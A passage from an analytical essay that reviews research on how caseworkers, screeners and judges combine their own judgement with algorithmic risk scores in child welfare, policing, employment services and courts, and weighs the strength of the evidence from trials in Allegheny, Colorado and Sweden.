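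Employment services face the same difficulty, since the person most likely to stay unemployed may not be the one a training course would help most. Kawakami and colleagues cite workshops at a job placement service where data scientists focused on predicting long-term unemployment, while caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of support.

### Both designs need a stated target

A mirroring score doesn't avoid these problems by predicting the screener's own decision, because it reproduces whatever past screeners were trying to judge. If half of them asked whether the child was in danger that week and the other half asked whether the family needed services, the model will fit a mixture of the two that nobody intended. It could agree with most of the staff's decisions even if the office as a whole neglected the question the law requires it to decide.

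A complementary score can deliberately have a different target, as Allegheny's does. This is reasonable if screeners know the difference and the agency tells them how to act on it. For example, a high score on a trivial allegation might be a reason to offer voluntary help. Loose descriptions of the Allegheny score make the difference harder to understand. The county calls the outcome "harm" on its web page, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the tool, refers to "adverse child welfare related outcomes" in the following months. A screener who thinks the score measures harm will naturally read an 18 as a judgment of the danger she is trying to assess.

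In the example with 1,000 reports, the perfect screener and the perfect score agree 76% of the time. If the screener followed the score instead of her own judgement, agreement would rise to 100%, but 220 families who needed a visit would not get one. All 240 original disagreements came from the difference in target, so they were not evidence that the score had added information. An agency can learn from its agreement rate only after it has established that the worker and the score are trying to judge the same thing, or has allowed for the difference.

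## What workers do when the score disagrees with them

A complementary score is useful only where it changes a decision. If a screener would have sent an investigator anyway, a high score makes no difference to that family, however much new information went into it. The cases that matter are those where the score and the worker's own judgement disagree. In most studies so far, workers in such cases usually keep to their own judgement.

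### Advice that people already agree with

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested this with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read short scenarios in which a mock AI system, similar to one the Dutch police were developing, advised them on fencing off a crime scene. The researchers varied whether the advice matched the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation, and collected 294 responses. Officers trusted and followed advice that matched their intuition, and had less trust in advice that did not. Explanations made no difference to their trust.

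When an officer follows advice to do what she already intended, this shows agreement rather than influence. Trusting advice more when it fits her own view isn't necessarily a bias either, because anyone who is usually right has some reason to think better of a source that agrees with her. To show a bias, researchers would need to know how often the officers and the system were right, but a mock system has no track record.

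### Automation bias and selective adherence

Critics of risk scores in government often fear that officials will defer to the software. Psychologists use the term automation bias for undue deference to an automated system, either despite contrary evidence or without properly looking for any. A worker may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or act on a false alarm. Most of the evidence comes from aviation and health care, where people are used to automation that works well.

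Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, looked for automation bias in three Dutch experiments. Participants played members of a school board who had to dismiss one of three teachers. They saw a personnel officer's written assessment of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that consultants had. They told everyone that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which to believe.

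Two of the experiments also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype. The lowest-scoring teacher had a common Dutch surname for some participants and a common Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others. The table gives the percentage of participants who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. The comparison of surnames includes only participants of Dutch descent.

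| Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5 | 11.9 | – | – |
| 904 citizens | 10.8 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 12.3 |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

Around nine in ten participants went against the score, whoever had produced it, and there was no sign of automation bias. But every group saw a score, so the experiments can't show how much it influenced people's decisions.

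The evidence for selective adherence is weak. The 3.7-point gap among citizens is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042, or 0.083 two-sided). Nearly all of it came from participants who believed consultants had produced the score. Of these, 12.9% dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% dismissed the Dutch one. With an algorithmic score, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that this difference between the two sources could also be due to chance.

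The pattern reversed among civil servants. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Those who had not known that public bodies use algorithms showed little of this distrust: 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants. Civil servants may also have given the answers they thought proper. In either case, recent news can affect how officials treat a score.

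Selective adherence would matter even if few people followed scores, because an unbiased score could still change decisions mainly for one group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky's pre-trial courts, in which judges were more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant.

### What caseworkers said in Douglas County

Unlike survey experiments, which use imaginary cases, the study by Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues used real ones from Douglas County, Colorado. Teams of caseworkers there meet to decide which reports to investigate. Researchers transcribed 41 video recordings of these meetings, which covered 207 referrals. In a trial, the county randomly gave some teams a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. It told those teams to discuss the referral and reach a view, then look up the score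 and take it into account.

When the score matched their view, the teams said so and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. Scores in the middle of the range didn't help them much. One caseworker said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what ..." The screen also showed the predicted removal rate at each score, which might have helped, but the teams discussed only the score.

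When the score surprised workers, they explained it away. They thought it gave too much weight to history or to a single factor such as alcohol, or missed the context. One team screened out a suspected neglect case with a score of 19. A caseworker argued that nothing suggested the child was malnourished, and that he did get soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces".

The researchers found only two decisions that a score had changed. One team had meant to screen out an unclear allegation of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. Another had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, it alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation. Overall, scores and decisions were not significantly associated (p = 0.72).

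The figure of two changes in 207 referrals understates the teams' willingness to change their decisions, because only some of those referrals went to teams with access to a score. The regression is also too imprecise to rule out a link between scores and investigations. Its 95% interval is so wide that the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be three times the odds at a score of 1, or less than a sixth of them.

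Some of the teams' objections were sound. The model left out the current allegation and the parents' criminal records, both of which the teams had read. But those gaps affect every score, including the ones the teams accepted without comment. People who look for faults only in scores that contradict them will nearly always keep their original view.

### Effects that faded

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. Vaithianathan helped develop Allegheny's tool. Because of a technical limit in the county's software, teams that met in the morning could see the score, but teams that met in the afternoon could not. The data cover October 2020 to September 2023, and the county introduced the tool in December 2021. There are about 130,000 records, one for each child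 on each referral.

With the score available, teams screened in fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the remaining low-risk reports to a less intrusive form of assessment. They did not screen in more high-risk reports. In the most detailed regression, the screen-in rate fell by roughly nine percentage points for both low-risk and medium-risk reports. The effects faded with time, even though teams seemed to consult the tool more often.

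The evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The main regressions use only 6,845 records. The county's timestamps from before the tool arrived were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon meetings, so nobody can check whether the meetings already differed. With the tool, morning teams screened in 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. The estimated reduction therefore depends heavily on statistical adjustments.

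The fading is also hard to interpret. Screeners may have lost interest in the score, or they may have learned from it. If they learned from it, they would apply what they learned in afternoon meetings too, and the gap between morning and afternoon would close even though the tool had worked. Haim and Vaithianathan raise both possibilities but doubt that screeners saw enough scores to learn much from them.

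The display seems to have affected decisions separately from the score itself. The label changes from "high" to "very high", and the colour from orange to red, at a fixed point on the scale. Teams investigated reports just above that point more often than almost identical reports just below it. No such rise appeared at the other boundaries, and at the lowest one the investigation rate unexpectedly fell.

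Haim and Vaithianathan see a dilemma in that a score workers are free to ignore may do very little, while a score with a larger effect needs a rule governing its use. They suggest that an agency could investigate every high-risk report unless the team overrides this presumption and gives its reasons. Allegheny's high-risk protocol already works much like that.

### When Allegheny's scores were wrong

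Some of the best evidence that overrides can reflect good judgement comes from a software fault. Early in the Allegheny tool's use, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the two scores in a sample of 11,802 referrals.

Screeners sent 66% of the reports with a "mandatory" flag to investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They coped better with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent on almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the reports sent on, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underrated ones and 15% of the others.

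A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from the score the model should have produced, which may itself have been wrong about the child. Screeners could also have produced the same pattern without noticing any error, by ignoring the score and reading the file as they always had, because the fault affected the score but not the file.

After the tool was introduced, screeners sent 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory flag to investigation, up from 58% before. That share was about the same whatever score the screen displayed, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. The tool may have prompted screeners to read the records more carefully, in which case part of its benefit didn't come from the score.

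*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* attributes the result partly to the fact that screeners could still see the original records and had experience reading them without a score. Screeners hired later may lack that experience. The screen showed no explanation of the score. If it had listed the model's inputs, screeners might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the records.

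### When ignoring a score is a mistake

For a yes-or-no decision, if the official is right more often than the score overall, she is also right more often when they disagree, because the cases on which they agree add equally to both totals. Suppose a screener is right about 80 reports in 100 and the score about 70, and they disagree on 38. She is right about 24 of the 38 and the score about 14. Unless she has some way to pick out those 14, she should keep her decision every time. She would then be making the best decisions she could, though she would look stubborn to an observer. If the two accuracies were reversed, always keeping her decision would lead to ten more mistakes in every 100 reports than following the score.

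Haim and Vaithianathan argue that it is "sub-optimal" not to rely on the score when the current report adds little information, because the score predicts removal better than screeners' decisions do. But screeners aren't trying to predict removal, so this doesn't establish whether the score or the screeners are right more often about which families need a visit.

A count of overrides therefore can't show whether workers are making mistakes, and their reasons are more informative. Teams in Douglas County defended four screen-outs by noting that the family was already in contact with social workers, or that the parents had been sent to a substance abuse counsellor. That can be a good reason even when the risk is high, because another investigation might add little. Another team dismissed a score of 19 because the parents' problems were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated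 them. But the developers had fitted the model to estimate how strongly past problems predict later removal, and the team offered no new fact about the family.

Workers can most easily defend an override by naming a fact the model lacked or a purpose its prediction doesn't serve. The objection that the score gives too much weight to history applies to every family with a history, so a worker can't use it to explain why one particular score is wrong.

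A screener can do better than always or never deferring to the score only if she recognises which disagreements to concede. Her own confidence and the score, the obvious guides, can together mislead her even when each is sound.

### Why a rational worker can be unable to use a good score

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that if a rational worker would investigate at a given score and a given level of her own confidence, she would also investigate if either were higher. They prove that such a worker sometimes cannot make the best decisions, even when the score is perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that 20% of the reports given a 20% chance of warranting investigation do warrant it.

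The following invented example covers 700 reports. Each cell shows how many of them warrant investigation.

| | Stated chance 20% | Stated chance 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Screener calm | 30 of 300 (10%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Screener alarmed | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

The score is calibrated, since 80 of the 400 reports in the first column and 150 of the 300 in the second warrant a visit. The screener's alarm is also informative, because 37% of the reports that alarm her warrant a visit, compared with 30% of the others. If the county considers a visit worthwhile when the chance that it is warranted is above 40%, it should investigate the reports in the 90% and 50% cells but not those in the other two.

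No consistent screener will do that. If she investigates a high-scoring report when she is calm, she will also investigate one when she is alarmed. That adds 200 visits, 140 of them needless. To avoid those visits and stay consistent, she would have to investigate no reports at all.

As in the earlier example of feuding relatives, the score is right on average but wrong within the groups formed by the worker's reaction. A more accurate model may not help. The proof applies even to a model that uses all the information in the records, because the worker's confidence also depends on things that aren't in them.

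Confidence alignment rules this problem out, because it requires that the chance of a report warranting investigation never falls as her confidence or the score rises. The right-hand column of the table breaks this condition by 60 percentage points. Since no real score will meet it exactly, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also define a looser version. It allows violations up to a tolerance *α*, after setting aside at most a share *α*/2 of the cases at each level of the worker's confidence. They prove that some consistent policy then falls short of the best possible average result by no more than

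*α* × (cost of a missed case + 1.5 × cost of a needless visit)

If a missed case is as bad as ten needless visits and *α* is 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.575 needless visits per report. This bound is loose, but it shrinks to zero as alignment becomes perfect.

An agency can achieve alignment by calibrating the score separately at each level of the worker's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. Allegheny's screeners already rate risk at three levels, so the county would need three calibrations. In the table, the screener would see 10%, 90%, 50% or 30%, depending on the records and her reaction, and could investigate whenever the number was above 40%.

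A score that uses the worker's own rating already includes her opinion. If she averages it with her own view, as she might reasonably do with an ordinary score, she counts that view twice. She should depart from the score only for reasons that her rating did not express.

### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for evidence in existing data on 471 people who had used AI advice in four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. In every task, people did better with the advice than without it. They did better than the AI by itself only at recognising cities, where alignment was also closest. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the link with alignment is only suggestive.

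Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment with 703 people, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65. She stated how confident she was that a card drawn at random from the pile would be red, and guessed its colour. Then she saw a calibrated AI estimate of the chance of red and could change her guess. Each estimate was used for two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the estimate implied and one with fewer.

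The researchers controlled alignment through the cards that players saw. One group saw a fair sample, and another saw one that exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of pile. A third group saw a misleading sample that made the redder pile look less red. At any given AI estimate, the more confident these players were in red, the fewer red cards there tended to be. A fourth group saw equally misleading cards but used an AI that the researchers had recalibrated with data from 302 other players.

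The largest violation of alignment was 0.06 with fair samples, 0.10 with exaggerated ones and 0.20 with misleading ones. Recalibrating the AI for misled players reduced their figure from 0.20 to 0.12. Players whose first guess was not the best one were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess in the two better-aligned groups than in the misled group. Recalibration gained only about 2 points.

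The large gain came from changing what players saw while the AI stayed the same. A county that buys a different score doesn't change what its screeners hear on the phone, so it could expect a gain closer to the 2 points. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think more data or a finer recalibration would achieve more.

The groups with better confidence alignment had less decision agreement, because their players' first guesses conflicted with the AI in more kinds of game. The misleading samples had pulled the cards towards the AI's estimate, so when a misled player was wrong, the AI was probably often wrong in the same direction and couldn't correct her.

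### Learning when to trust a score

Workers have to learn from experience when to trust a score. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that alignment can make this easier. With three levels of confidence and 20 possible scores, a screener without alignment may have to learn separately what to do in each of 60 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only three cut-offs, one for each level of confidence.

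Regret is the total loss over *T* cases from not yet knowing the best policy. Without alignment, the worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(levels of confidence × possible scores × *T*). With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps it to the order of √(levels of confidence × *T* log *T*), so the number of possible scores no longer affects this bound.

In tests on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, learning algorithms that took advantage of alignment learned with less regret than one that did not, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was the income-guessing task, where the violations of alignment were worst. Nobody has yet shown that alignment helps people learn faster.

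The theory also assumes that the worker learns the right answer after every case, whatever she decided. That is true of a doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive, but a call screener who screens out a report seldom learns what a visit would have found. The theory further assumes that the model and its alignment stay the same while the worker learns, but Allegheny replaced its model twice in the first three years.

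### Alignment and new information

A score can be perfectly aligned with a screener's confidence even if it uses only information she lacks. Suppose 30% of reports warrant a visit. The screener is alarmed by two thirds of these and by one third of the others. A score built from records she has never seen is high for three quarters of the reports that warrant a visit and for one quarter of the others, and its errors are independent of hers. The chance that a report warrants a visit is 7% if she is calm and the score is low, 22% if she is alarmed but the score is low, 39% if she is calm but the score is high, and 72% if she is alarmed and the score is high. The chance rises with both her alarm and the score, as alignment requires.

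A score that exactly copies the official's judgement is also aligned, as long as her confidence is at all informative, but it never gives her a reason to change her mind. Alignment makes a score easier to use well, but it doesn't measure how much the score can add to her judgement.

New information and alignment can conflict when the meaning of the information depends on something the worker knows. Five earlier reports are much more worrying if they came from teachers and doctors than if they all came from the ex-husband who is on the phone now. A model that counts reports but ignores who made them could easily produce a misaligned score. Its developers could restore alignment by dropping earlier reports, but they would lose the information those reports give about other families.

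Multicalibration keeps that information if the screener's rating reflects her doubts about the caller. It needs a lot of data, though, because the score must be calibrated separately at each level of confidence. In the card game, the researchers reduced the AI's estimates to five values at each level, and a coarser score can give a worker less information. The county could instead show the screener that five earlier reports had raised the score, and let her ask who made them.

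In Allegheny's early data, screeners' ratings had no clear association with the score. Two judgements can be perfectly aligned without being associated, so this is not evidence of misalignment. To test alignment, the county would need to check whether, among reports screeners had rated equally risky, those with higher scores more often needed a visit. It could check this only for families an investigator had visited, and screeners chose many of those families partly because of these ratings and scores.

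## Whether workers and scores together produce better outcomes

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in Colorado and measured harm to children using statewide hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone has investigated the family. Their trial is the strongest evidence so far that workers with a score can do better than workers without one.

### The Colorado trial

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Three or four teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which new reports to investigate. Some of the developers of Allegheny's score also built the one these teams used, and it predicted the same outcome on the same scale. It drew most of its predictive power from the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the current allegation.

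When a family first came up, software randomly assigned it to have a score or not, and the family kept that assignment if somebody reported it again. After the team heard the allegation read aloud, one member looked up the family, and the screen showed a score for each child if the family had been assigned to have one. Managers encouraged teams to use the tool but did not require it. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases that had one. The analysis covers 4,681 children.

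Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after the report, because an investigation can lead to a visit, for example when a social worker finds an untreated illness.

| Kind of visit | Visits per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (such as emergencies) | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
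| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six measures fell, though none of the declines is significant at the 5% level. A harm index that weights the six equally fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). That is about a ninth of the gap between children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial and the others, who scored 0.46 standard deviations lower on the index.

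A few children may account for most of the fall in the index. About 0.6% of children ended up in the worst 1% of the whole sample with the score, compared with 1.5% without it, or roughly 20 fewer children. If those children would otherwise have been about six standard deviations worse off, they alone would explain the fall. That is plausible, since children in the worst group were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations worse than average.

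Teams sent investigators in about 30% of cases whether or not they could see the score, so the county did not get this result by investigating more families. Teams also did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score. Anyone who judged the tool by how often decisions agreed with the score would have concluded that it had no effect.

Teams chose different children to investigate when they had the score. The children they screened out with the score later had 0.06 standard deviations less harm than those they screened out without it, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Among the children they sent to investigation, investigators found an injury in about 11% of cases with the score and 6% without it. The clearest example is the group with a score of 20. Children in this group who were screened out without the tool later had harm almost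 0.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 0.1 for those screened out with it (p = 0.070). Teams with the tool still screened out many of the highest-scoring families, but they were apparently better at choosing which ones.

There are good reasons not to investigate every family with a high score. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year, so another visit might have added little. Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams were partly judging who would benefit from a visit, which the score does not predict.

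### How a score can help people who already have its facts

The teams could already look up nearly all the information that went into the score. If we measure overlap by the facts workers could find, the score should have added almost nothing.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could spend more of the discussion on what that history meant for the new allegation. They looked for signs of this in the notes teams wrote during their meetings. When the score was available, notes mentioned siblings or custody in 63% of cases, compared with 59% without it (p = 0.059). Words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", appeared in 69% of cases with the score and 65% without it (p = 0.039).

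The benefit was also concentrated in difficult cases. The harm index fell by about 0.10 standard deviations in the half of cases where the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", and did not fall in the other half. The pattern was the same when discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes were compared with shorter ones. Among children who had recently been to hospital for a reason linked to maltreatment, the index fell by about 0.31 standard deviations, even though the teams could not see medical records.

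I would put less weight on the notes than on the hospital records.

The list of timing words includes "past" and "history", so part of the rise may mean only that teams talked more about the history the score summarises.

A simpler explanation is that the tool reminded people to think about the family's past, whatever number it showed. The trial partly tests this. In 11% of the cases assigned a score, the team tried to see it but the system had none to show, and those children did no better than children in the comparison group. However, the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.06 standard deviations to a rise of 0.10, which is too wide to rule out an effect as large as the main one.

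Grimon and Mills also offer a mathematical model of their findings, in which the score makes workers' impressions of risk less noisy. Supporters of a mirroring score also claim less noise as its main benefit. Since nobody in Colorado received a mirroring score, the trial cannot show whether one would have helped as much.

### How firm the result is

The researchers' plan before the trial included the six kinds of visit but not the index that combines them. Most other ways of combining them give similar results. The least favourable result comes from counting each visit once, even if it was for two reasons. That count fell by 13% (p = 0.100).

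The random assignment also had problems. The organisation that ran the software accidentally overwrote some families' assignments, so the analysis leaves out 238 children. A later attempt to repair this moved another 80 children from the comparison group to the group with scores. Under the assumption about those 80 that is least favourable to the tool, the fall in the index shrinks to 0.041 standard deviations (p = 0.101).

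New reports and removals did not change significantly in the trial, though it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. The estimated savings depend on the roughly 20 children in the worst group. Maltreatment costs the public at least $62,500 per child, so preventing 20 cases would save at least $1.25 million, compared with about $280,000 for two years of the tool. Many of those children may already have been maltreated before the trial, which would reduce the savings.

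The results for separate groups are less certain. Girls, Hispanic children, Black children and children in low-income families suffered more harm than other children when workers did not have the score. These gaps shrank by 55% to 82% when workers had it, but none of the changes is statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to a problem with a software command.

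Grimon and Mills also found a change in who was investigated. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 43 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated when the team did not have the score (the figure in the paper's text is 60, but its main regression gives 43). When the team had the score, the difference was about 2 points. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. When Grimon and Mills used the full scale from 1 to 20, as they had planned, the change was no longer significant.

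### Workers with a score against the score alone

Teams using the score produce a joint gain only if they also do better than the score alone. State law barred the county from letting a score decide, so Grimon and Mills simulated that policy. They ranked the children in the comparison group by score and assumed the county investigated the top 30%, the same share that the teams investigated.

When the rule agreed with the team's decision, the analysis used the child's real outcome. When the team had investigated but would not have done so under the rule, the analysis assumed the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This assumption favours the score. When the team had not investigated but would have done so under the rule, the analysis subtracted an assumed benefit from the harm the child suffered, and repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

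For any benefit below one standard deviation, the teams with the score did better than the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is encouraging, given how generous the assumptions are to the score. But the rule is a weak comparison because it ignores the allegation. It would pass over a child with no history and a clear report of sexual abuse, a case the county must investigate by law. A model that included the allegation might do much better.

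The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, with no sign that harm to these children would have fallen further. The trial therefore provides fairly good evidence that the score improved the teams' decisions, but only suggestive evidence that the teams and the score did better together than either would have alone.

The earlier trial in Douglas County, where meeting transcripts showed teams explaining away surprising scores, cannot confirm or contradict this. According to Grimon and Mills, the researchers found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but had too little statistical power to detect effects on what happened to children later. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and randomising teams by day instead of randomising families weakened it further. If half the teams have the score, a family that comes up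 three times has a seven in eight chance of meeting at least one team that can see it, so the families with and without scores end up having had much the same treatment.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny

Allegheny has far more Black families in its system than the Colorado county, so it offers a better test of how a score affects racial gaps. In the 2026 version of their study, Rittenhouse and colleagues analyse almost 80,000 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to send a report to investigation if it involved a Black child. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterwards.

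The overall gap widened again in later years, but the narrowing lasted among reports with scores of 18 to 20. The gap in that group fell by 6 points, or about two thirds. Most of these reports fall under the high-risk protocol. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the protocol's default caused much of the narrowing, and they warn that a score without a default may have different effects.

The gap in removals within three months also narrowed. Reports that the law requires the county to investigate serve as a comparison group, to account for other changes in the county. Relative to that group, the gap fell by 1.7 points, or about half, though the estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

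A smaller gap could leave children worse off if the county achieved it by ignoring families who needed help. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted the screened-out reports that were followed by a removal within six months. These misses fell from 15 to 12 per 1,000 reports involving White children and from 30 to 27 per 1,000 involving Black children. The improvement came from the high-risk reports, as one would expect if the default was responsible. Investigations that found nothing to substantiate the allegation also became less common for both groups, but they became more common among the reports that the county had to investigate anyway.

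These gains are measured by the outcome the model predicts, since a miss is defined by removal. They also come from comparing one period with another, and two of the three researchers helped build the tool. The pattern across risk levels makes a coincidence less likely, but it is not outside evidence like the Colorado hospital records.

The racial gap narrowed in different ways in the two places. In Colorado, teams with the score investigated fewer low-scoring Black children. In Allegheny, the default seems to have led to investigations of more high-risk White families whom screeners would previously have screened out. Both changes made the treatment of the two groups more equal, but Allegheny's did so by investigating more people.

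*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that if Allegheny's score had made the decisions by itself, the gap between Black and White children's investigation rates would have been 20 percentage points. When workers made the decisions using the score, the gap was 9 points, which was also somewhat smaller than before the tool existed. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole report and corrected for things the algorithm could not take into account.

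The 20-point figure is for a hypothetical policy of letting the score decide, which nobody at the county proposed. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were better. Cheng and colleagues found that the score predicted the outcome it was built to predict more accurately than the workers did, but that the workers had a different goal. Together, the workers and the score did worse than the score alone by one measure, and better than either alone by another.

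Human discretion does not always reduce racial gaps. Cheng and colleagues contrast their result with Albright's study of bail hearings, in which judges who saw a score produced larger gaps than either the score alone or judges before the score was introduced.

### Swedish caseworkers who did worse than the algorithm

The clearest evidence that combining workers and scores does not improve outcomes comes from Sweden's public employment service. Its caseworkers decide whether an unemployed person should look for work alone or join a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. An algorithm predicts the person's chance of finding work within six months and uses this score to recommend one or the other. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score.

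Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied about 131,000 of these decisions, made by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing whom they will meet, so each caseworker sees a more or less random selection of people. Rambjer could therefore compare caseworkers who often depart from the recommendation with those who seldom do.

The service aims to help the people least likely to find work and to raise employment as much as possible through its programmes. These aims can conflict because the people at greatest risk of staying unemployed may not be those who gain most from the programmes. A caseworker could therefore be right to override even a perfect prediction of risk.

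To test the first aim, Rambjer looked at the people whom caseworkers left to search for work alone. A caseworker who is good at spotting who needs help will leave alone the people most likely to find work, so a high share of those people should soon have jobs. Nobody knows how the people sent to programmes would have done by themselves, so Rambjer estimated this from the differences between caseworkers who saw similar people but sent different shares of them to programmes.

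If each caseworker had left the same number of people alone but let the algorithm choose them, the share who found work would have been 1.3 percentage points higher. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. As a group, caseworkers did slightly better than chance according to the paper's table, but slightly worse according to its text.

Caseworkers also fell short on the second aim. They departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases on average, which lowered the share of all jobseekers in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points compared with always following it. The effect after twelve months was smaller and not statistically significant, and only about half the sample had been followed for that long. Earnings over both periods were about 3% lower.

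The algorithm relied heavily on data about the jobseeker's postcode, and the service replaced it in April 2023 because it performed poorly. The service had also weakened it by varying the cut-offs by how long someone had been unemployed. Without that change, fewer than 5% of caseworkers would have outperformed it.

Bad predictions may be only part of the explanation. When caseworkers turned down a recommended programme because they thought someone would soon find work, those people did find work more often than average. But this finding rests on only 69 cases, and another table in the paper gives lower employment rates for the same group. Caseworkers also gave other reasons, such as that the person already had some work or did not want to take part. They may have been trying to respect people's wishes or avoid pointless courses, and employment figures do not fully measure success at either.

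The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their prospects justified. Caseworkers tried to correct this apparent bias by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. Their aim was reasonable, but employment then fell among the Swedish-born and did not change among immigrants.

### What might separate success from failure

Earlier research on courts gives reason to expect results like Sweden's. Rambjer cites a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which found that judges who overrode bail recommendations made less accurate predictions on average. Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study of sentencing found no detectable improvement in public safety. Judges responded to the risk scores but were often lenient towards young defendants, whom the scores rated as high risk. Youth can be a reason for a lighter sentence even if it raises the chance of another offence, so those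 judges, like Allegheny's screeners, were not simply trying to predict.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found no joint gain on average. Grimon and Mills summarise it as suggesting that people and AI are more likely to do well together when the people have more knowledge of the task than is built into the software and know where their advantage lies.

Colorado fits this description. The teams had heard the allegation, and everyone knew the model had not used it. At the end of the trial, supervisors still correctly described the score as a summary of history and not a measure of all future danger. Grimon and Mills suggest that leaving some information out of a model can help, because it makes clear what the worker is there to contribute.

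But having information the algorithm lacks is not enough. Swedish caseworkers talked to each jobseeker, and most of them still did worse than the algorithm. They may have been less able to use what they learned because they saw only a recommended category. A caseworker who sees the category "independent search" cannot tell whether the person qualified easily or only just qualified, in which case a small doubt should change the decision.

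Group discussion is another possible explanation. In Colorado, somebody who wanted to dismiss a score had to persuade four colleagues, while a Swedish caseworker decided alone. Yet the teams in Douglas County also discussed their cases and mostly kept to their original view. Within the Colorado trial, larger teams did not reduce harm measurably more than smaller ones, though some gaps between groups narrowed more. Team size was not randomly assigned, so even that result may have another cause.

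A clear target probably matters as well. Colorado's teams had written rules about which allegations justified an investigation, and they could treat the score as background to that question. Swedish caseworkers had to balance two aims with no rule for weighing one against the other, and they could add aims of their own.

Part of the contrast may also come from how the researchers measured success. Rambjer's first test measures almost exactly the outcome the Swedish algorithm was built to predict, which gives the algorithm an advantage. The Colorado trial measured hospital visits, which its model was not built to predict, so the teams had more room to improve on it. This difference cannot explain why Swedish caseworkers also lowered total employment, but it is a reason not to treat the two studies as a simple win and loss for human judgement. The comparisons also differ, because the Colorado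 trial mainly compares workers with and without a score, while the Swedish study compares caseworkers' decisions with the algorithm's. Swedish caseworkers might have done even worse without a recommendation.

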